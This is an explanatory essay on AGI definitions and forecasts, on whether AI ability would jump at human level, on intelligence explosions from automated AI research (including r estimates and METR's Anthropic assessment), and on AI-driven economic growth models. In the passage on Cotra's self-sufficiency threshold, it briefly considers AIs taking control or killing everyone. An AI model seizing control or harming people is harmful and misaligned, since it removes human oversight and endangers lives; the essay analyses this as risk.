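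The models of late 2026 may not meet all four conditions, although the list looks easy for them. In February Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But these are three different models, and GPT-3 scored only about 78% on Winogrande. The SAT condition is a bigger obstacle, because a model trained on much of the public web almost certainly had more than ten SAT exams in its training data. Read strictly, the condition could disqualify every leading model, however good at mathematics.

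The Loebner condition depends on a contest that no longer exists. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest. The median forecast was July 2031, but the question closed a month after it opened with the result "Ambiguous". Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, a question about another contest, had the same result.

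The question about weakly general AI can still be resolved because it only requires a test "of the type", but somebody has to decide which tests are equivalent. GPT-4.5's five-minute chats with students might count, or the test might need expert judges and hours of conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a forum post, calls the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can try new tricks when a machine gets good at the test, whereas an exam stays the same. Metaculus has shown a median forecast of May 2029 for a separate question about a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges.

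These details probably explain some odd movements in the forecast. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a page on a betting site, records an earlier median of 18 October 2025. By June 2026 the Metaculus median was June 2028, even though models had improved enormously, and later that year it moved up to September 2027. One person who had bet against 2025 gave the Atari game and the "unified" condition as reasons. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone will bother to run a strange set of tests.

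The table gives the later Metaculus medians, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets, and some individual estimates.

| What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, as defined above | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| General AI: a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembly of a complicated model car, and high scores in academic knowledge and programming | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
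| Superintelligence, counted from weakly general AI | 28 months later (8 to 117 months) |
| All human cognitive abilities (Hassabis, early 2026) | "Could arrive in 5 years" |
| Over 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' score (Khoja, 2025) | 50% chance by the end of 2028 |
| AI that can automate AI research (Todd, early 2026) | 25% chance before 2029 |

Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, so these medians put superintelligence ten months before the first "general" AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters can't be added exactly, but this order is possible because a superintelligence could exist before anyone had shown that a robot can build the model car.

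### Several thresholds in place of one

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks people should stop using the term AGI. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud. From a distance, the cloud was easy to point at, and it mattered little that people meant slightly different parts of it. The best systems are now inside it, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others. One person may use "AGI" to mean a chatbot with tools, while another means AI that could run civilisation without us.

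Toner suggests naming the milestone and the change it is supposed to trigger. For example, the milestone could be fully automated AI research, and the expected change much faster progress in AI. Todd suggests that a company has reached this milestone when its progress would slow more if it stopped using AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers. This could happen while AI still couldn't do most other jobs, so a forecaster waiting for AI to match people at everything might miss it.

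AI as adaptable as people would probably cause huge and permanent job losses. Workers whose jobs disappear have usually been able to move to jobs that machines can't do, but that would no longer help if an AI could learn the new job as quickly as they could. Showing that a system had reached this threshold would take months of real work, because a game that takes minutes is weak evidence of whether it can learn a job over time.

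In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes "a completely self-sufficient AI population" as the threshold. The AIs and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations and data centres, mine quartz for silicon and manufacture new chips. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

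Cotra's threshold is closely connected to the risk of extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would lose the people who kept their power on. She acknowledges that AIs could take control before then, while still relying on people for physical work, so the earlier period isn't safe.

The threshold also depends on what companies let AI do, since an AI able to run a power station isn't self-sufficient while people still run the stations. Cotra thinks this is an advantage. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. The drawback is that nobody can run the test, so observers would have to judge how much the supply of chips and power still depended on people. Cotra expects a period when they can't tell.

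Toner also lists AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Reaching this milestone would change how people ought to treat AI, but it need not arrive with any of the others, since a system could automate research without feeling anything.

The term "AGI" still has some advantages. It is short and familiar to people who follow the subject, although Todd says only about 10% of the public know what it stands for. Toner accepts that vagueness can also be useful, as in the slang "AGI-pilled", which describes someone convinced that AI will soon be very good and enormously important. She would use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because that term, though also vague, still refers to something far enough away to be useful.

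Todd gives a better reason for keeping a term for human-level AI. While an AI has serious gaps in its abilities, it remains a tool, because people have to work alongside it to fill them. Once those gaps close, it could work independently, more like an addition to the workforce. Milestones for particular abilities don't describe that change.

How useful the term "AGI" is will depend largely on how close together its thresholds are reached. If automated research quickly produced AI that could do everything else, all the thresholds might be reached within a year or two, and "when AGI arrived" would describe the period well enough. If robots that can maintain a power station take another decade, a single date for AGI would be badly wrong for at least one threshold.

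## Whether ability would jump once AI reached human level

Whether the thresholds for AGI arrive close together depends partly on how fast AI improves after reaching roughly human level. Some researchers expect AI to pass human level and keep improving at the same rate. Others expect a discontinuity, meaning a jump in ability well above what the earlier trend predicted for the same period.

### Is human level a special point?

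The case against a jump starts from the biological limits on human brains. Their size depends partly on childbirth and the supply of food, neither of which limits a data centre. Engineers who improve a program a little every month could take it past the average adult, and then past the average graduate, by doing the same work as before. Goertzel's description of human level as "an arbitrary point" fits this view.

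AI progress might even slow down near human level, because language models start by imitating text that people wrote. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that people may struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. It adds that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid these limits by having a model try many solutions and learn from the ones that work. That method isn't capped at human level, but it may be slower in fields such as biology, where checking an answer can require a costly experiment.

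The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that AI will cross the human range quickly because the range is narrow. All human brains have much the same design, so on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the least and most able adults would be almost side by side. The range looks wide to us because we mostly compare people with each other. An AI that took decades to reach the bottom of the range might reach the top within months, and its progress would seem sudden.

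This argument needs a scale that can compare a mouse with a mathematician. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale with equal units, as temperature has in degrees Celsius, so any claim about the size of a leap depends on the measure. Chess does have an agreed scale, and the human range on it is wide. A beginner might be rated 800, Magnus Carlsen peaked at 2,882, and the best programs are rated about 3,600, though on separate lists. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is almost three times the gap between Carlsen and the programs.

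Machines have taken very different amounts of time to cross the range.

| Task | Lower part of the human range | Top of the range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1962: beats a good amateur | 1994: takes the world title | 32 years |
| Chess | 1967: beats a club player in a tournament | 1997: beats Kasparov | 30 years |
| Go | 1968: beats a complete beginner | 2016: beats Lee Sedol | 48 years |
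| Naming objects in photographs | Late 2013: about 12% errors | Early 2015: under 5% errors | Just over a year |

Two people also took the photograph test. The one who had practised more made 5.1% errors and the other 12%. Go programs were weak amateurs for most of their 48 years, but AlphaGo went from beating the European champion to beating Lee in only five months. Progress in mathematics has also been quick. GPT-4 scored four out of ten for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale in 2023, and three years later an OpenAI model produced the proof on the Navier–Stokes equations.

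The narrow-range argument therefore looks wrong about the twentieth century and more plausible now. The faster crossings probably owe a lot to general learning methods and much larger budgets. But crossing the human range quickly doesn't mean that machines improve faster once they reach human level. Chess programs, for example, kept improving after 1997, but at no obviously faster rate than before.

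### Smooth gains that look like jumps

An AI's results can change suddenly even when its abilities improve smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the task in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% reliability it finishes about 60%. Someone who saw only how often the AI finished the task would think a useless system had become a useful one, although its reliability on each step had risen by only nine percentage points.

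The next table shows what happens if the AI's error rate on each step halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | 50-step tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.625% | 73% |

The AI improves at the same rate throughout, but its success rate rises by 7 percentage points in the first year and 25 in the third. Real agents can also notice their mistakes. If an agent that gets 90% of steps right learns to catch and repair nine out of ten errors, only 1% of its steps still fail, and it finishes 60% of the tasks. Halving its errors every year would take more than three years to achieve the same result. A jump in finished tasks could therefore come from either gradual improvement or a new skill.

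This problem was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, used the term for abilities that larger language models have but small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. Three-digit addition was a well-known example. The second-largest version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of these sums right, while the largest, about 13 times its size, got 80%.

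Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. A sum counted as correct only if every digit was correct, so a model could keep getting better at individual digits while its score stayed low. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the jumps they examined became smooth curves. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by using all-or-nothing scoring.

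A jump in a model's score need not mean a jump in the model's ability. But a shopkeeper can't use a total with only two of its three digits correct, so the jump in usefulness was real. Researchers can also find a smooth measure more easily after an ability has appeared than they can use one to predict which ability will appear next.

AI companies do have one fine-grained measure, pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems or follow instructions. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI published its own. Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises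 tasks and is rewarded for success, so a steady fall in loss would not rule out a jump that came from that stage.

### What the broad measures show

Combining many tests gives a better view of the trend than any single one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve:

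score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. As C passes D, the score can rise sharply even if C rises steadily, so the formula allows for the illusion of a jump in the 50-step example. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This 1.95-fold increase just missed the factor of two that Ho and colleagues had set for declaring an acceleration. Their method also produced false alarms, finding an acceleration 38% of the time on average in invented data that had none.

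Later evidence supports the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit treated reasoning models, such as o3, separately from older models, with a one-off jump at the start and then improvement two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, in which models get five tries to submit working code and can't use outside tools, showed no speed-up.

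The size of the speed-up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a speed-up of 90% on the index but only 40% on METR's time horizons, where it came six months later. The measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. A new training method therefore seems to explain the speed-up better than reaching human level does, since models improved fastest where that method worked best.

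Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, is a better candidate for a jump. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, it scored 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's version of the index. The trend was rising about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed it, was only about one point above the old trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for Mythos's score, including chance, more computing power, and AI beginning to speed up its own development. One model is too little evidence to choose between them.

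### When AI does the research

The strongest argument for a jump in ability is that AI could take over the work of improving AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines". Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". To start one, a machine would only need to be better than people at AI research.

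A company that built an AI able to do research could run millions of copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. In one set of tests, an AI working on a research task for up to eight hours produced about 500,000. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would devote all its capacity for running models to research.

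These researchers would look for ways to get more or better AI work out of the same chips, which is called software efficiency. Each improvement would in effect enlarge the AI workforce, which would then look for the next one. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above one, holds steady if r is exactly one, and slows down if r is below one.

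Suppose a company has put in 100 units of research effort so far and its AI workforce supplies another 100 units a year. The number of chips stays fixed. The total doubles to 200 after 12 months. If r is 1.5, software efficiency has by then grown by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83, so the workforce now supplies 283 units a year. The next doubling requires 200 more units, which takes 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, efficiency has grown by a factor of only 1.41, and the next doubling takes 17 months.

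| Round | Total effort at the end | Time if r = 1.5 | Yearly effort afterwards | Time if r = 0.5 | Yearly effort afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 12 months | 283 | 12 months | 141 |
| 2 | 400 | 8.5 months | 800 | 17 months | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 6 months | 2,263 | 24 months | 283 |

This example assumes, for simplicity, that the workforce grows only at the end of each round. The software improves in both cases, so AI helping to build better AI is not enough to cause an explosion. Even when r is 1.5, progress speeds up round by round without a single leap, though it could look like a leap to anyone who saw only the company's public releases.

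### Whether the returns are high enough

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below one. Paper counts are also a crude measure of effort, because ideas spread between fields. For example, language models rely on a technique that came largely from computer vision, but its inventors' effort doesn't count as language research.

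Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. They assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

The starting pace is very uncertain. It comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold a year. They based this on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the possible values ranged from onefold, meaning no improvement, to 50-fold. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the improvement might come from better training data instead of better algorithms. An AI workforce might find it harder to keep supplying better data than to keep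 adjusting code.

The 76% figure also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is implied by the averages Chan and colleagues use. As Ord explains, models of this kind usually assume that doubling the workforce less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work, an obstacle that Chan and colleagues also list. If doubling the workforce exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the value of r matters more than this assumption.

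Kaplan's account of Anthropic supports the view that software matters a great deal. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most to models' recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates have typically been too high. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because a company may need to run many experiments to find an algorithm that lets the final training run use less computing power.

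### Chips, training time and leftover work

If research needs experiments, millions of AI researchers could be left waiting for chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computing power and one-third on people. In a standard economic model, increasing only labour would then give a third of the return from increasing both. Their central estimates of r would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would slow. The same adjustment would reduce the r of 1.5 in the worked example to 0.5.

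The researchers might get around the shortage by testing ideas on small models, but small tests can mislead. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also from Epoch AI, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Its inventors tested it in 2019 on models so small that memory was hardly a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on computing power is mixed and that more data from companies could settle the question. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

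In many economic models of the feedback loop, ability grows towards infinity by a particular date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. A large training run can last three months or more, and at three months a round, a company would get only four rounds a year. Each round could still bring a much bigger gain than the last, and companies can improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

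Tasks that AI can't do also limit how fast research can go. If people have to do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. With 1% left for people, the limit is 100 times, and with nothing left, people no longer limit the speed. Automating the last few tasks could therefore matter more than automating everything before them, which is the best reason to expect a sudden change. However, the company would already be doing research much faster by then, and it could move its staff to the remaining tasks.

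*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research that its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest unaided, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the rest, so the actual speed-up could be larger.

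*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists Chollet among the critics who think fundamental limits or diminishing returns would stop AI from rapidly improving beyond human control. Such limits exist, but nobody has shown they would take effect before AI had improved enormously. Critics and enthusiasts both assume a value of r that nobody has measured under full automation.

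### Speed-ups inside laboratories

Research at AI companies has already sped up, but it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that coding used to take half a researcher's time and estimates that each researcher now gets about 2.5 times as much done. Overall research would speed up less, because it also needs computing power.

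Kwa also takes the eightfold increase in code as evidence that thinking time is not a strict bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time coding and every line required a fixed amount of thinking, even instant coding could at most double their output. But some of the new code may be long-winded or barely useful, and Kwa acknowledges that researchers may write more of it because it has become fun.

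People are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. This is one reason METR (2026) gave little weight to an Anthropic staff survey, along with the survey's size and framing. The Redwood Research essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

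The best evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published after eleven weeks of work at the company. METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the previous 19 months. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, on the website Bot Mutiny, puts the estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Those 19 months mostly came after the speed-up of April 2024, so this would be a second speed-up.

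Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the benchmarks put the acceleration at 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

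The public models alone would suggest a smaller change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Companies may therefore see faster progress well before it shows in products. Mowshowitz also reports that forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

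Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Models also improve through larger training runs, so doubling overall progress may require finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. That search needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that labour has sped up roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

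Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and he calculates that counting this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli is counting the compute researchers use to test ideas. If he is right, researchers could be much less than ten times as fast, and part of the speed-up would depend on buying more chips, which a purely software-driven explosion could not rely on.

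A doubled pace of research doesn't show that r is above one, because a useful tool can raise the pace once and leave it at the new level. A pace that kept rising after the company stopped adding staff and chips would be strong evidence, but no company has tried that. Cotra's headline extrapolation, in which superintelligence arrives within a year, assumes that the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes her assumption harder to dismiss but does not establish it.

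### Before or after AGI

AI systems could automate AI research before they qualify as AGI under definitions that cover the whole economy. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies know this work better than any other. The companies also stand to gain a large advantage over their competitors by automating it. A system that did all AI research could still fall short of OpenAI's definition because it had no body, or lose points for poor hearing on Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

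The jump could also come after AGI, if AGI is defined less demandingly. Hardly any well-educated adults could do the work of a leading AI researcher, so a machine that matched a well-educated adult in all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues might be little help in designing its successor. AI arguably met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition in 2023, when it could complete only very short research tasks by itself. Even in September 2026, GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

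Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the trend in time horizons continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months. They call such extrapolations tentative.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a version of this threshold, which applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the condition, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic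 could meet the doubling condition while people still chose the research questions, long before AI could do the whole job.

Fully automating AI research would bring the other thresholds closer only if the returns were high enough. With r well above one, an AI that could do only AI research might soon design successors that matched experts at other desk work, though robots would take longer to build. If r were below one, a company could automate all its AI research and still wait years for a system that could do every other job.

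## From capable machines to economic growth

Economists can agree about what AI will be able to do and still forecast very different economies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other experts to suppose that by 2030 AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median economist expected the US economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050 under that assumption, and by 2.5% without it. The economists' 80% range ran from 1% to 7%. The experts disagreed more about what such AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

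Some researchers think economic growth of 30% a year is possible. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with about 20 years at 3.5%.

### More output, more workers

A company can use its profits to build a second factory, but it can't produce the workers to staff it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI able to replace workers would remove this limit. They call growth explosive when world output in one year exceeds its previous record by at least 30%.

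Their main argument starts from a standard model of growth:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output and A is the level of technology. K is everything that investment can increase, which would now include AI workers as well as machines. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Research raises A, but new ideas get harder to find. An estimate for the US economy implies that doubling research eventually multiplies A by only 2^0.32, or about 1.25.

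Doubling both K and research would therefore multiply output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Investors could put part of the extra output into more AI workers, machines and research, so each doubling would take less time than the one before. Growth would still accelerate if doubling K raised output by only a little over 60%, since 1.6 × 1.25 is 2. This feedback loop resembles the one in AI research but involves the whole economy, including power stations and chip factories.

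Something similar happened for much of history, when more output supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu think this history supports the model, though they admit it requires extrapolating far beyond anything economists have observed.

They also show that growth could be explosive without any new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, growth exceeds 30% when the computing for one AI worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimated that it did cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the right figure were 10¹⁶, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. The economist Pascual Restrepo cites a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for the brain, so this version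 of the argument depends heavily on an uncertain estimate. It also leaves out the cost of robots. Falling chip prices lower the cost of an AI worker, and the actual price of AI labour would be much better evidence than estimates of the brain's computing speed.

Land and energy would eventually limit growth, but perhaps not soon. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people could use about 1,000 times as much energy as now and build on about 100 times as much land. They give about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen this century.

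### Nine free tasks out of ten

The main objection is that an economy needs many kinds of work at once. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses and no extra nurses can't treat many more patients.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily people replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative price of one task reduces its relative use by about 5%. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcest tasks limit total output.

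Suppose an economy has ten tasks, with one worker on each and an elasticity of 0.5. Its output is

Y = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where x₁ is the amount of work done on the first task, and so on. This is the harmonic mean, which Fourati also applied to AI test scores. With one worker on every task, output is 10/10, or 1.

If machines do nine of the tasks in unlimited quantities for free, nine of the fractions shrink to zero, leaving only the tenth. If none of the nine displaced workers move to the tenth task, output is 10/1, or ten times the original level. If they all retrain and join it, x₁₀ becomes 10 and output is 10/(1/10), or a hundred times the original level.

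Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold result to argue that even partial automation could bring explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the same kind of formula to argue for caution, because unlimited output on nine tasks still leaves total output finite. They also prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which cuts the tenfold gain to 2.7-fold and the hundredfold gain to 27-fold.

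No one has measured the elasticity of substitution between all the tasks in an economy. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, while Jones and Tonetti cite a review with an average estimate of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the capital-labour estimates, because those include firms' ability to automate more tasks.

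The history of computers gives some support to the lower figures. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate. Since 2000 the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%, because the price of computing has fallen faster than people have found new uses for it.

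Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of everything software now does would raise output by only about 2%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. They find that unlimited automation of mental work that now accounts for a third of output would raise output by half at the same elasticity, and by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

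But these calculations assume that nothing else changes, so the displaced workers produce nothing in other jobs. If they were just as productive in the remaining jobs, the 50% gain would become 125%. Turning an office worker into an electrician takes time, but twenty years is long enough for many people to retrain and for young people to choose different careers.

### The last few tasks

As in AI research, automating the last few tasks could matter more than automating all the others. The next table extends the ten-task example. "Unlimited" means machines can do any amount of an automated task, and "100 times" means they do 100 times as much of it as people originally did. Output starts at 1.

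| Tasks left to people | Unlimited, workers stay | Unlimited, workers move | 100 times, workers stay | 100 times, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 9 | 53 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 17 | 83 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| None | No limit | No limit | 100 | 100 |

With unlimited machines and workers who move to the remaining tasks, automating one percentage point of tasks a year would raise output by only 2% in the first year. Growth would reach 4% halfway through and 23% in the year that the share of tasks done by humans fell from 10% to 9%. Output would quadruple in the year that share fell from 2% to 1%. A country could therefore automate most of its work before any sign of explosive growth appeared in its figures.

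The two right-hand columns show how much this depends on the assumptions. If the machines do 100 times as much as people once did and workers can't change jobs, automating the last 1% of tasks doubles output. If workers can change jobs, automating that 1% adds almost nothing, because everyone has already moved into those few tasks and human work on them is no longer scarce. So the final step to full automation causes a jump in output only if machines are almost unlimited or workers can't move into the remaining jobs.

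The supply of machine labour will be limited at first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computers in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. If AI added nine times the existing human input to every task, even full automation would raise output only tenfold.

Some tasks may never hold back growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work and live performance is probably supplementary. Jones and Tonetti's formula makes every task essential, and they include professional sport among the jobs that people may keep for decades. If machines could do everything except play football, growth in their model would eventually depend on footballers getting better. Restrepo's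 distinction seems much more realistic for sport, though it is harder to say whether childcare or medical decisions are bottlenecks.

Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all useful work at some finite cost in computing power, controlling robots where necessary. Machines eventually take over at least part of all bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power does. If AI also does the science, output grows faster still:

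growth in output = growth in computing power × (1 + 1/β)

Here β, unlike the β in the earlier model, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing power grows by 10% a year, output grows by 15%.

Restrepo says this is not a growth explosion, because growth settles at a steady rate. Yet by his figures, the world's computing power rose a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, or about 29% a year. Output growing at that rate would almost meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. Computing power might grow more slowly once it made up most of the economy, and Restrepo allows that the resource may have to include energy. But part of the disagreement is over whether "explosion" means very fast growth or growth that keeps getting faster.

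### Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth might change over time. Their model includes the bottlenecks and the feedback loop, in which automation increases output, which pays for more research, which leads to more automation.

In the first simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, in line with the paper's estimate for US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed at its initial rate. The growth path for the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines will eventually be able to do every task.

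In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, an impossible result that means the model no longer applies. If some tasks do always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

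To estimate how many tasks businesses had automated, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when machines had taken them over. They call this measurement "heroic". If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. These figures affect the dates but not the general argument about bottlenecks.

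Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model assumes new ideas improve every task, whereas inventors would focus on whatever was holding the economy back. In the ten-task economy, a company that automated the tenth task would remove the only remaining limit on output, so it could expect huge profits. But strong incentives don't guarantee success. Hospitals have had good reason to automate nursing for decades and still employ many nurses.

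Coey also thinks the model should include AI that improves itself and "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment. Adding digital workers would bring the model close to Erdil and Besiroglu's. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

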